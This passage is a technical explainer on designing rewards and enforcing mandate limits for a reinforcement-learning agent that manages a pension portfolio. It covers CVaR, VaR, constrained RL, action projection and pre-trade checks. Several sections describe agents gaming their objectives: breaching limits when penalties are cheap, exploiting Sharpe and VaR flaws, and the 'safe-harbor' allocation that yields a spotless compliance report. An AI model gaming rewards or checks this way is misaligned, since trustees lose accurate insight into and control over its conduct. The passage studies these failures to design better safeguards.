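min over z of { z + E[max(L − z, 0)] / 0.01 }

An agent trained to limit conditional value at risk (CVaR) learns to avoid holdings that do badly in a crash, while ordinary ups and downs have little effect on its training. This takes a great deal of data, because only the worst 100 of 10,000 simulated years determine CVaR at the 1% level. The policy therefore depends heavily on how the developers simulated crashes. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the whole distribution of future rewards and not only the average, so a developer can calculate CVaR or any other risk measure from the result. The developer also has to choose the period over which to measure CVaR,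 because a limit on daily CVaR still allows many moderately bad days to add up to a very bad year.

Savers often have a goal, such as having enough to pay pensions in 2040. This translates directly into a reward of 1 if the account reaches the goal by the deadline and 0 otherwise. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) cites a result by Browne that the best way to maximize the probability of reaching the goal is to buy a binary option, a contract that pays a fixed sum or nothing.

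An agent that cannot trade options can get a similar payoff by gambling near the deadline. Suppose the account holds EUR 100 million on the last day and the goal is EUR 101 million. With a daily equity volatility of 1% and flat bond prices, the account has a 7.6% chance of reaching the goal if it holds 70% in shares and a 0.6% chance if it holds 40%. The agent will have moved to 70% beforehand, because the extra risk doesn't reduce its reward. Finishing EUR 10 million short scores the same as finishing EUR 1 short. If the account is safely above the goal, the agent cuts its risk to the minimum.

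Halperin and colleagues describe a milder alternative that Dixon and Halperin developed for retirement savings. The agent follows a target path for wealth, and the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, so a large shortfall brings a much larger penalty than a small one. The agent also gets feedback throughout the period instead of a single yes or no at the end.

### High scores for a losing strategy

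A strategy that gains 0.05% on 99.5% of days and loses 15% on the rest loses money on average, but about 29% of its 250-day records contain no losing days. Selling insurance against market crashes produces roughly this pattern of returns.

| Measure | True value | In a 250-day record without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily return | −0.025% | +0.05% |
| Average daily log return | −0.032% | +0.05% |
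| Average daily power utility, a = 2.6 | −0.043% | +0.05% |
| Sharpe ratio, annual, with a riskless rate of zero | −0.38 | Infinite |
| 99% VaR, one day | No loss | No loss |
| 99% CVaR, one day | 7.5% loss | No loss |

VaR fails even when the probabilities are known exactly. Crashes happen on 0.5% of days and a 99% VaR leaves out the worst 1%, so the strategy could lose 50% in each crash and still pass. CVaR averages the losses over that worst 1%, half of which are crash days, so it reflects the crash losses. The other measures also give the right answer if the data contain enough crashes.

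More data may not be enough. A strategy that gains 0.005% a day but loses 15% on one day in 2,500 also loses money on average, yet 37% of its ten-year records contain no losing day. An agent trained on one of those records would learn that the strategy is safe, whichever reward in the table was used.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out which strategy has the highest possible Sharpe ratio when a manager has no skill but can trade options freely. Let p be the real probability of an outcome and q the probability implied by market prices. The best return in that outcome, above the riskless rate, is:

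x = m + c(1 − q/p)

Here m is the average and c is a positive constant. Investors pay extra for protection against crashes, so q is well above p in a crash. In a market where each month is either a crash (p = 1%, q = 3%) or ordinary, a manager aiming for an average of 0.2% a month would earn 0.3% in ordinary months and lose 9.7% in a crash. With a realistic range of outcomes, the best strategy sells both call and put options, which gives up large gains and risks huge losses in return for a steady premium.

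A perfect stock picker has a surprisingly low Sharpe ratio by comparison. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined an analyst who always knows which companies will outperform others in the same industry, buys the better half and bets against the worse half. With US data from 1981 to 1999, this analyst would have made money every year, typically between 20% and 140% in a single industry. The Sharpe ratio across all industries would have been only 4.26, because the ratio counts variation among large gains as risk.

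Investors have lost money to this flaw. Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund, claimed in 1998 to have the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry. According to the press account that Goetzmann and colleagues cite, it offered steady monthly profits unless certain stocks fell by more than 30%, apparently in part by selling options that would pay out after such a fall. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly USD 43 million.

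The agent in the example account can't sell options, but it can produce a weaker form of the same pattern by buying shares as they fall and selling them as they rise. This earns small profits while prices move back and forth, but loses money in a long decline. Goetzmann and colleagues also found that a manager who wants the highest Sharpe ratio should borrow to invest more after a poor start, which matches how the differential Sharpe ratio behaves after losses. The mandate's 40–70% range limits how far the agent can take either tactic.

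*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Ingersoll and Welch, 2007) found that gaming can substantially improve popular performance measures even when trading is expensive. The measure it proposes as manipulation-proof is close to an average of power utility over the return history. This is a good argument for training on power utility, since a strategy without real information can't raise its expected score. The measure can still give the wrong result on a short record, as the table shows. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz) describes a companion test, the "doubt ratio", which estimates how risk-averse an investor would have to be to prefer cash to the fund. An implausibly high ratio is a reason to look for hidden crash risk.

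Firms have had the same difficulty in paying human managers. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) showed that it is very hard to write a performance contract that rewards skilled managers and screens out the rest, even with postponed bonuses and clawback clauses. Clawbacks can't work on an agent because it isn't paid, so its developers have to catch problems with its reward before it trades.

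### How a VaR limit can enlarge the worst losses

Trustees might add a VaR limit in the hope of compensating for a reward that underweights risk. Basak and Shapiro studied an investor who maximizes expected utility under such a limit, which caps the probability that wealth ends the period below a floor. For the pension account, the floor might be EUR 90 million and the cap 1%.

In good markets this investor behaves much like one without a limit. In moderately bad markets the investor buys enough protection to finish exactly at the floor. In the worst 1% of markets the investor buys none, because protection is most expensive there and the limit permits a loss of any size as long as losses below the floor are rare enough. Paying for protection in moderately bad markets also leaves the investor with less money in all the others, including the worst.

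In Basak and Shapiro's calculations, the shortfall below the floor in the worst markets was 1% to 10% larger with a VaR limit than without any limit, although the limit was supposed to reduce such losses. The shortfall was often two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under a cap on the expected size of losses. The VaR-limited investor also sometimes held more shares than an investor without a limit. This happened when markets had fallen and it was uncertain whether wealth would end above the floor, because a large bet on shares could bring it back above that level.

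These results come from a model in which prices move smoothly and investors can buy protection against any outcome. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps and found that the investor moved towards full protection, which eased the problem. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg found that when many investors in a market follow VaR limits, the limits tended to reduce volatility but in some cases made extreme losses more likely.

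The example account is mostly safe from this effect because its VaR test works as a cap on the equity weight, and the agent can't buy protection for some outcomes and leave others uncovered. If the trustees later allowed options, the agent could meet a VaR limit in the way Basak and Shapiro describe. The trustees would then do better to limit CVaR, or to cap the loss in a set of specified crashes.

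### Rewards for a ten-year horizon

A pension fund cares about results over decades, so its agent needs a discount factor γ very close to 1. A common rule of thumb puts the agent's horizon at 1 / (1 − γ) steps. With daily decisions, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 days, while a horizon of ten years, or 2,500 trading days, needs γ = 0.9996. The variance-penalty reward also requires γ close to 1, because otherwise the discounted sum no longer approximates the investor's expected utility.

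A longer horizon makes learning slower. Suppose the account's daily return has a standard deviation of 0.5%. The discounted sum of future returns then has a standard deviation of about 3.5% with γ = 0.99 and about 17.7% with γ = 0.9996. Moving 5% of the account from bonds to shares for one day changes the expected return by only 0.0008% in either case. With the higher γ, the agent has to detect this effect in a sum with 25 times the variance, so it needs about 25 times as many samples for the same precision. A critic helps little, because most of the variation in a decade's market returns is unpredictable. The data are also limited, since fifty years contain only five separate ten-year periods.

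One remedy is to have the agent decide monthly. Ten years is then 120 steps, and γ is about 0.992. The total noise over the decade hardly changes, but each decision lasts about 21 trading days and has a correspondingly larger effect. However, the agent reacts slowly and has few past decisions to learn from. Halperin and colleagues describe splitting the work between one agent that sets broad targets each quarter and another that makes finer adjustments each month.

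### Plans that the investor later wants to abandon

Mean-variance objectives have a separate problem over long periods. Suppose the trustees choose the plan that maximizes expected wealth in ten years minus a penalty for its variance. After some months, they would no longer want to follow that plan, even if their preferences had not changed. *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation* (Basak and Chabakauri, 2010) starts from this problem, known as time inconsistency.

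A simplified version of the account shows why. Assume shares are expected to return 4% a year above cash with 16% volatility, cash earns nothing, and the mandate's limits do not apply. Suppose that, with the chosen penalty, the best plan begins with EUR 60 million in shares. The plan then requires about EUR 76 million in shares if the account soon falls to EUR 90 million, and about EUR 44 million if it soon rises to EUR 110 million. Raising risk after losses and lowering it after gains brings the possible final values closer together, which reduces the variance measured from the first day.

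But once the account has fallen to EUR 90 million, the outcomes that began with a rise are no longer possible, so there is no reason to steer towards them. Trustees who solved the same problem again that day would want about EUR 60 million in shares. They would see the agent buying heavily in a falling market and might well stop it, even though it was following the plan they had approved.

Basak and Chabakauri used dynamic programming to find a plan that the investor has no reason to abandon. The investor can instead commit in advance to the original plan. Cong and Oosterlee (2016) note that researchers have discussed such commitment for pension plans, and cite Basak and Chabakauri's objection that a real investor may have an incentive to depart from it. Commitment makes more sense for a fund whose rules bind future trustees than for one whose board can change the plan at its next meeting.

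The daily variance penalty largely avoids the inconsistency because it penalizes each day's risk as it arises, but it doesn't measure the variance of final wealth exactly. The derivation in Halperin and colleagues assumes that returns are independent from day to day and that the sequence of portfolios is known at the start. An agent that changes its holdings in response to returns violates the second assumption. Log return has neither problem, since its sum is the log of total growth whatever the agent does.

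### Inferring the reward from past decisions

If trustees can't agree on a reward formula, they could let a program infer one from a good manager's past decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of situations and decisions to search for a reward that would make those decisions sensible. Halperin and colleagues describe a method that estimates an investor's risk preferences from past trades and gives the inferred reward to an agent, which looks for a better policy. A reward can also carry over to new conditions more easily than a direct copy of the manager's trades.

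Infinitely many rewards fit the same record of decisions. Suppose a manager held 60% in shares for ten years. Under the formula for power utility, this is equally consistent with a risk aversion of 2.6 and an expected return of 4% above bonds, or a risk aversion of 3.9 and an expected return of 6% above bonds. The manager may also have stayed at 60% only because it was the benchmark and they could have been fired for departing from it. These explanations lead to different decisions when conditions change.

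Researchers narrow the choice by making extra assumptions, often that the manager's decisions were close to optimal. Halperin and colleagues consider this hardly appropriate in finance, where a decision can be called optimal only relative to some benchmark. One method avoids the assumption by learning from a ranking of better and worse records. In a 2022 study by Halperin, Liu and Zhang, a program ranked funds with similar mandates by past performance, inferred a shared reward, and used it to advise human managers on changing their allocations. But ranking by performance can still miss risks that have not yet caused losses. A fund that had sold crash insurance during ten calm years could rank near the top, and the inferred reward would then favour the same strategy.

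Halperin and colleagues also suggest asking a portfolio manager to rank trades that the agent proposes, much as developers use human ratings to train language models. Unlike historical records, these rankings can cover situations that have not yet occurred, such as a 40% fall in shares while a pension fund's account is already near its drawdown limit, so the developers can find out what the trustees would want before the agent has to act.

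## Training the agent to stay within its limits

An agent trained without a limit will usually not follow it. In *Investor Preference-Aware Portfolio Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Tam and Yeung tested five published reinforcement-learning systems against seven trading constraints, including limits on risk, turnover and industry weights, over 814 days of US share trading. Most of the systems' designers had not planned for such constraints. The best system met all seven on an average of 0.2 days. When the researchers paired an agent with a separate search program that adjusted its portfolios, the pair met all seven on 577 days with shares from the S&P 500 and on 765 days with shares from the Dow Jones index.

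Developers can train an agent to choose permitted allocations itself, instead of correcting its choices. They can do this through the reward, the range of actions the agent can output, or the training loss.

### Putting a price on breaches

The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward on every day with a breach. Suppose the penalty is 5 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or EUR 50,000 on the example account, and the agent forecasts that shares will beat bonds by 0.2% tomorrow. If it holds 100% in shares instead of the permitted 70%, the extra 30 points add an expected 6 basis points, or EUR 60,000, before trading costs. This is more than the penalty, so breaching the limit raises the agent's expected reward. The penalty only lowers the training score, and the pension fund never receives the EUR 50,000.

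A flat penalty also favors large breaches over small ones. With the same forecast, going to 75% would earn only 1 basis point, so the agent either stays within the cap or goes far beyond it. A developer can avoid this by penalizing each percentage point above the cap. With a penalty of 0.1 basis points per percentage point, a breach raises the agent's expected reward whenever it forecasts that shares will beat bonds by more than 0.1% in a day. The average expected gap is about 0.016% a day, so the agent stays within the cap most of the time and breaches it when its forecasts most strongly favor shares.

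A huge penalty for breaching a limit would outweigh any forecast gain, but it can make the agent too cautious. During training, the agent tries random variations around its preferred weights. If those variations have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the agent has to aim for 63% equity to keep accidental breaches of the 70% cap down to 1% of attempts. It may then keep aiming that low in real trading, where the random variations are gone.

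Rare, large penalties can also disrupt learning. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated balancing tasks with a penalty of 100 for each dangerous move and 1,000 for a failure. On the pendulum task, agents trained with PPO either fell back on their most cautious behaviour or kept triggering the emergency override, whatever weight the reward gave to the task's other goal. Algorithms that reuse stored experience performed better.

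A penalty is even harder to choose when the mandate permits a certain level of something, such as an average volatility of 8%. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off, so reaching a particular level takes trial and error. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Of the 20 coefficients they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, 14 left the average near 50% and six raised it to 75% or more. A value between those they tried might have worked, but each attempt requires a full training run.

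Ramirez and colleagues also object that someone can relax a requirement by lowering its penalty coefficient, which looks like routine tuning. If a developer cuts the penalty for exceeding the equity cap from 5 basis points to 3, the agent has less incentive to stay within it, even though the mandate's cap is still 70%.

### Giving the agent a budget for breaches

A constrained Markov decision process states the permitted level directly. Alongside the reward R, the developer defines a cost C, for example 1 on a day with a breach and 0 otherwise, and a budget d. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual form. The agent maximizes its expected total reward J while its expected total cost J_C stays within the budget:

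maximize J subject to J_C ≤ d

Developers usually solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable penalty:

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0 of { J − λ(J_C − d) }

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The constant η sets how fast λ moves. Suppose the budget is 1% of days and λ starts at zero. λ rises by 1 basis point for each percentage point over budget and falls at the same rate under it. If the agent breaches on 6% of days in the first batch of simulated trading, λ rises to 5 basis points. If it breaches on 3% of days in the next batch, λ rises to 7. If it then breaches on only 0.5% of days, λ falls to 6.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation".

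PPO needs only a small change to use this method. A second critic predicts costs, and the algorithm scores each action by A_R − λA_C, where A_R and A_C are the amounts by which the action's reward and cost exceeded the two critics' predictions.

On the classifier task, Ramirez and colleagues met the 70% target with 15 of 20 values of η. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest penalty that met the requirement, and the multiplier λ added about 5% to the training time. But the method can be unstable. If λ adjusts too slowly, the agent goes over budget for a while, then λ overshoots and the agent becomes too cautious. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel reduced these swings by adjusting λ according to how fast the cost is changing as well as its level.

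A budget of 1% of days allows an average of two or three breaches a year, but they need not be spread evenly. Over a twenty-year simulation it allows 50 breaches, enough for every trading day of a ten-week crisis. For some limits, training encourages this clustering, because λ is the same every day and the agent uses its breaches where they earn most. In calm markets the example account's VaR limit is looser than its 70% equity cap, so the agent has no reason to break it. At a daily volatility of 2%, however, the VaR limit permits only 43% equity. The agent would therefore use its whole budget in volatile markets, when the trustees most want the limit to hold.

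The ESG experiment by Li and colleagues gives some idea of how far a worst day can exceed a budget set for the average. On US shares, the agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier reached 1.81 times its budget on the worst day, only slightly less than the 1.84 times for a fixed penalty. When they repeated the test with 30 European companies, the agent trained with the multiplier reached 4.7 times its budget, compared with 6.7 times for the fixed penalty and 8.7 times for an agent without constraints.

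Haroon and colleagues compared a Lagrange multiplier with a hard override on the balancing tasks. On a simulated drone moving in two dimensions, the best version of the Lagrangian agent violated the safety rule 35% of the time, and the final version 59%. With the override, the agent never violated it. The Lagrangian agent also had no violations when a different learning algorithm was used on a more complex drone. The method can therefore work well, but a developer can't assume that an agent will respect a limit just because the training objective includes it.

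Another approach lets λ vary with the market's state, so that a breach in a crisis is penalized more heavily. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that using a neural network to set these multipliers worsens the swings in training, partly because the network can penalize safe situations that resemble dangerous ones. It proposes a correction that stabilizes the multipliers. But λ acts only during training, so once developers freeze the policy and deploy it, λ no longer rises to correct the agent if it starts to breach more often.

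### Limiting the probability of a large loss

Trustees may care about a whole year more than about single days. They might accept at most a 2% chance that the account loses more than 10% in a year. This is a chance constraint:

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε

Here C is the total loss over the year, ℓ is 10% and ε is 2%. A developer could count the simulated years with losses above 10% and penalize the agent based on the count. But when the probability of such a loss is near 2%, a batch of 100 simulated years contains only about two of them, and one more or fewer changes the estimate by half. Estimates of CVaR have the same problem.

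Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use every simulated year instead. They estimate the mean μ and variance σ² of the total loss and apply Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance as long as μ is below ℓ:

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

The right-hand side is at most ε when:

(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)²

For ε = 2%, the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the average loss. If losses followed a normal distribution, 2.05 standard deviations would be enough.

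The difference matters a great deal for the example account. Suppose the account holds 40% in shares, the lowest weight the mandate allows, and gains 4% a year on average with a volatility of 6.4%. A 10% loss is then 14 percentage points below the average. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a loss at least that large is 1.4%, which meets the 2% limit, but Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that it is below about 17%. To guarantee 2%, volatility would have to be 2% or less, which is impossible with 40% in shares. The method would therefore find no acceptable policy, even though the account may well meet the limit.

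The variance depends on the square of the whole year's loss, whereas the agent learns from daily costs. Without discounting, the square splits into daily terms:

c_t² + 2y_t c_t

Here c_t is the day's loss and y_t is the total loss so far, which the agent observes as part of its state. The same loss therefore adds more to the cost in a year that is already bad.

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on a simulated walking robot with a limited battery, a navigation task with hazards, and a small grid of icy tiles. They set ε at 2% and trained 30 agents per task. Over the second half of training, 100%, 87% and 87% of the agents stayed within the limit on the three tasks, in that order. For the closest competitor, which used CVaR, the figures were 0%, 87% and 53%. The method's caution reduced the reward somewhat. On the icy grid, its reward was 0.67, compared with 0.93 for the CVaR method.

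In the robot task, the actual rate of exceeding the limit was 0.2%, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have put the probability at about one in a billion. This is a good reason to prefer a cautious inequality to a normal distribution. However, none of the tasks involved a market, and the inequality depends on accurate inputs. If the simulator contains too few crashes, the estimated variance is too low and the guarantee fails.

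### Making forbidden allocations impossible to choose

A developer can enforce limits on portfolio weights by designing the agent's output so that it cannot express a forbidden allocation. Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing requirements directly like this whenever the structure of the requirements allows it.

The most common version is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores x into weights:

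w_i = exp(x_i) / Σ exp(x_j)

If the network produces scores of 1.0 for equity, 0.5 for bonds and −1.5 for cash, softmax converts them into portfolio weights of 59%, 36% and 5%. The weights are always positive and add up to 100%, so the agent can't borrow or take short positions. But softmax alone doesn't stop it from putting 90% in equity.

Winkel, Strauß and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex Decomposition for Portfolio Allocation Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, handle up to two further limits by dividing the money into parts. They first rewrite each cap as a floor on everything else. A 70% cap on equity, for example, is the same as a 30% floor on bonds and cash together. The example account's equity range then works as follows:

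1. 40% of the account goes to equity.
2. 30% goes to bonds and cash, and the agent chooses the split.
3. The agent divides the remaining 30% freely among all three.

If the agent splits the second part 90/10 between bonds and cash, and the third part 50/40/10 between equity, bonds and cash, the account holds 55% equity, 39% bonds and 6% cash. Whatever the agent chooses, equity stays between 40% and 70%.

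The two floors can also overlap. If a mandate requires 70% in low-carbon companies and 50% in European ones, at least 20% has to be in companies that are both, so the method allocates that part first.

The researchers tested 100 random pairs of limits on portfolios of 12 Nasdaq-100 shares and cash. In a backtest on 2021, their agents earned an average of 55%, compared with 52% for the better of two penalty methods, 50% for a Lagrangian method and 33% for random permitted allocations. The confidence intervals for the top two results overlap, and the backtest covered only twelve monthly decisions in a very good year for technology shares. The gap was clearer in the simulated market on which the agents had trained.

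Two limits are too few for the example account, because this division would still allow 60% in cash. Winkel, Strauß and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Policy Optimization for Constrained Allocation Tasks*, removed the restriction to two limits by having the agent choose one weight at a time. Before each choice, an optimizer calculates the range of weights that still lets the whole portfolio meet its limits. In the example account, equity can be 40% to 70%. If the agent chooses 65%, bonds can be 20% to 35%, and cash takes the rest. If it chooses 45%, bonds have to be 35% to 55%, because cash can't exceed 20%.

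On a 13-asset portfolio with five limits, this method had no breaches. The five penalty, Lagrangian and similar methods it was compared with all had breaches and earned lower returns. An untrained agent puts half the money, on average, into the first asset it considers, so the first assets initially got too much weight. Winkel and colleagues corrected this by adjusting the starting parameters. The method has to solve a series of optimization problems for every decision, which is quick for three holdings but slow for hundreds.

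The paper leaves limits that change with the state to future work. The example account has two such limits: its 5% turnover cap depends on the previous day's holdings, and its VaR limit depends on current volatility. Both become ordinary limits on weights once those inputs are known, so a developer could recompute the permitted ranges every day. Sometimes no allocation would satisfy every limit, for instance when volatility is above 2.15%, and the program would then need to apply the mandate's rule that the equity floor overrides the VaR limit.

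Some methods restrict only the agent's average action. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), who study portfolio choice in markets that switch between regimes, let the agent explore with normally distributed actions and ban short positions only in the mean. Because a normal distribution has no bounds, the agent can still try forbidden holdings. If its mean equity weight is 65% and its exploration has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about 16% of its trial allocations exceed a 70% cap. This does no harm in a simulator, provided the deployed agent always uses the mean.

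### Adding compliance to the training loss

Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, tried to teach an agent a full mandate without restricting its actions. Their agent divides money among ten exchange-traded funds every day: five in equities, three in bonds, one in gold and one in silver. A statistical model labels each day as a bull, bear or crisis regime, and the limits change with the label.

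| Rule | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest concentration (sum of squared weights) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Equity | 40–80% | 15–50% | 0–30% |
| Bonds | 10–40% | 25–60% | 30–100% |
| Commodities, at least | 0% | 5% | 15% |

No fixed portfolio can satisfy all three columns, since a bull market requires at least 40% equity and a crisis allows at most 30%.

The method adds a term to PPO's training loss. For each rule, it computes the slack, which is the distance between the portfolio and the limit, and turns it into a score:

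score = S(50 × min(slack, 0.02)) / S(1), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In a bear market, equity may not exceed 50% of the portfolio. A portfolio with 48% or less in equity scores 1 on this rule, one with 50% scores 0.68, and one with 55% scores 0.10. Multiplying the scores for all the rules gives an approximate probability that the portfolio complies. The method averages this probability over eight portfolios drawn from the current policy, takes the negative logarithm, multiplies it by a weight of up to 0.15 and adds the result to the loss.

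Because the score changes smoothly with the portfolio weights, training can compute exactly which way to move each weight to improve compliance, whereas a penalty in the reward gives the agent only a number after it acts. Once a portfolio meets a limit with 2 percentage points to spare, the method stops pushing it further inside that limit. It also prevents the agent from raising its score by exploring less.

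Yıldız and colleagues trained on data from 2005 to 2020 and tested on data from January 2021 to May 2026. They repeated the training five times from different random starting points, and the results below for trained agents are averages over those runs.

| Method | Days in breach | Crisis days in breach | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | 96.2% | 100% | 116% | 0.76 |
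| The same, with the regime as an input | 97.9% | 98.1% | 92% | 0.69 |
| Penalty in the reward | 33.4% | 56.5% | 59% | 0.74 |
| Compliance term in the loss (weight 0.15) | 4.8% | 25.2% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Equal weights in all ten funds | 7.2% | 100% | 70% | 0.88 |
| Simple rule-following allocation | 0% | 0% | 58% | 0.80 |

The new loss worked much better than the penalty, although the results cover only one penalty weight. The median remaining breach was also smaller, at 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 20 for unconstrained agents. Giving an unconstrained agent the market regime as an input did not help. That agent raised its equity weight from 55% in bull markets to 68% in crises, whereas the agent with the compliance term cut it from 49% to 23%.

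The trained agent's breach rate of 4.8%, or about 12 days a year, is less impressive next to the equal-weight portfolio's 7.2%. Holding 10% in each fund complies on every bull and bear day and fails on every crisis day. The agent complied on most crisis days but breached on some of the others, so its overall rate was only 2.4 points lower.

The agents found the equity cap hardest to keep to on crisis days, breaching it on an average of 25% of them, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points between training runs. There were only 97 such days, and the breaches occurred partly because the agents were slow to respond to the change of regime. Giving the compliance term a higher weight did not solve the problem. The overall breach rate fell steeply as the weight rose to about 0.03, then levelled off near 5%.

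The rule-following allocation starts from equal weights and adjusts them to meet the current regime's limits. It never breached a rule and had a Sharpe ratio of 0.80, against 0.60 for the trained agent. Over about five years that gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the training added value. Yıldız and colleagues attribute the agent's lower return to a conservative mandate in a market that favoured shares. That can explain why the agent trailed the unconstrained agents, but not why it trailed the rule-following allocation, which had the same mandate and earned 58% instead of 40%. A likelier reason is that the agent learned little about which funds to prefer within each asset class, because heavy random exploration during training obscured the differences in return.

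The test also set trading costs to zero, although the agent could trade every day. The researchers argue that costs would reduce the unconstrained agents' returns most, since they trade far more. That is reasonable, but the test doesn't show how the trained agent would compare after costs with the rule-following allocation, which trades little except when a crisis begins or ends. In the example account, using the full 5% turnover allowance every day would cost EUR 1.25 million a year, or 1.25% of the account. The agent with the compliance term earned about 6.4% a year before trading costs.

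The training objective used by Yıldız and colleagues adds two terms with a fixed weight, so a large enough gain in return can outweigh a loss in compliance, although they describe their method as promoting compliance directly instead of trading it against return. The smooth score makes the trade-off much easier to learn from, but it doesn't make the limits hard.

### The safe-harbor effect

In an earlier version of the experiment, the limits for different regimes overlapped, and the agents held nearly the same portfolio in every regime. Yıldız and colleagues call this the safe-harbor effect. If one allocation satisfies every regime's limits, the agent can hold it and never respond to the market.

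In one experiment, four sets of rules overlapped to increasing degrees. With the least overlap, the agent's equity weight differed by 26 percentage points between regimes, and it breached the rules on 4.8% of days. With the most overlap, the difference was 1 point and there were no breaches. A compliance report on the agent with the most overlap would show a perfect record, even though the agent barely changed its equity weight between regimes, which the changing limits were meant to make it do.

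In the example account, a 40% equity allocation satisfies the VaR limit at any daily volatility up to 2.15%. An agent trained with a heavy penalty for VaR breaches could stay at that allocation permanently. If shares are expected to return 4% a year more than bonds, holding 40% instead of the benchmark's 60% would cost the fund about EUR 800,000 a year in expected return. Trustees can look for such allocations before training by checking whether any are permitted in both calm and volatile markets. Their existence isn't a mistake in itself, but trustees who want the agent to cut risk in a crisis have to write limits that require it or make sure that the reward encourages it.

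### Which limits need an outside check

The example account's weight ranges and its ban on borrowing should be built into the action space, so that the agent can't break them to earn a higher return. This restricts only the weights the agent chooses. If it chooses 69.9% equity and shares rise before the order goes through, the account can still end up above the 70% limit. A wrong price or a programming error can have the same effect, so these limits also need a separate check before each order.

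The turnover cap and the VaR limit can also be built into the action space if the developer recomputes them daily. The outside check on VaR should use its own volatility estimate, because a check that uses the agent's estimate will miss the same breaches the agent misses.

Yıldız and colleagues aimed to do without such a check in their experiment, but even they call one "non-negotiable" in production. Training is still useful alongside it. A check on their unconstrained agents would have had to change the portfolio almost every day, so it would in effect have determined the investments. With the compliance term, it would have had to make a change about once a month.

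A Lagrange multiplier suits preferences that the trustees state as averages, such as an ESG budget, but it is a poor way to enforce a ban. Even with an average, the trustees have to accept that the agent will exceed the budget on some days, and someone has to compare the actual average with the budget.

The drawdown limits most need outside enforcement. Training with a chance constraint can make a 15% drawdown less likely, but the mandate requires trading to halt when one happens, and the agent's policy may then be to buy more shares. A separate program has to track the account's peak value and stop the agent.

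## Checking orders before they reach the market

An agent trained to respect its limits can still output an allocation that the mandate forbids, so the asset manager needs a separate program to check the agent's orders before they reach the market. This program applies fixed arithmetic that does not depend on what the agent has learned. It should have its own price feed and record of holdings, because neither the agent nor the program will catch a wrong price that both receive.

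The program can correct a request or block it. Correction works well for target weights, since there is usually a permitted allocation close to the one requested. An individual order that breaks a limit is better blocked. If it is ten times too large, for example, something has gone wrong, and the program shouldn't replace it with a guess at the right order.

### Finding the nearest permitted allocation

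The usual correction is projection, which replaces a forbidden allocation with the nearest permitted one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write it as an optimization problem:

minimize ½‖ũ − u‖² subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0

Here u is the agent's request, ũ is the replacement, and s(x, ũ) ≤ 0 stands for the limits that apply in the current state x. The term ‖ũ − u‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of weights. A request that already meets the limits passes unchanged.

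Suppose the agent in the example account asks for 85% equity, 10% bonds and 5% cash. Equity must fall to its 70% cap, which frees 15 points for bonds and cash. Splitting them equally would keep the distance smallest but leave bonds at 17.5%, below their 20% floor. Bonds therefore get 10 points and cash gets 5, so the nearest permitted allocation is 70/20/10.

The account holds 60% equity, 35% bonds and 5% cash. Reaching the 70/20/10 split the agent requested means trading 15% of the account's value, but the mandate allows only 5% a day. The program therefore makes a third of the change, which brings the account to about 63/30/7. It sells EUR 5 million of bonds, buys EUR 3.3 million of equity and keeps the rest as cash. If the agent repeats its request and prices stay the same, the account reaches 70/20/10 on the third day.

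A developer could instead make the 5% limit part of the projection. The allocation nearest to the request is then 65/30/5. Both versions satisfy the mandate, but their equity holdings differ by EUR 1.7 million on the first day, so the mandate should specify which one applies.

The check also has to let through trades that reduce an existing breach, even if they don't end it. In the earlier example, volatility jumps while the account holds 70% equity, and the agent needs six days of selling to bring VaR back under 2%. A check that rejects every trade that leaves VaR above 2% would reject the first day's sale, and the account would stay at 70% equity. When no allocation meets every limit, projection has no solution, and the program applies the mandate's rule for conflicting limits.

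Markgraf and colleagues call an action safe only if the system can also stay within its limits afterwards. Engineers can sometimes guarantee this for a drone, because they know well how it can move, but nobody can guarantee it for a portfolio, where price moves alone can cause a breach. Leaving a margin below the limit helps. If the program stops buying shares when they reach 69% of the account, share prices can rise by 4.8% overnight, with bond prices flat, before the account breaches its 70% cap.

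### The order controls in EU rules

Once the program has permitted weights, it turns them into orders, which must pass a different set of checks. In the EU, these come from RTS 6, the European Commission's technical standard for investment firms that trade by algorithm. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed the checks with national supervisors in 2024, after a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had the checks, but practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published in February, explains how supervisors should read the rules.

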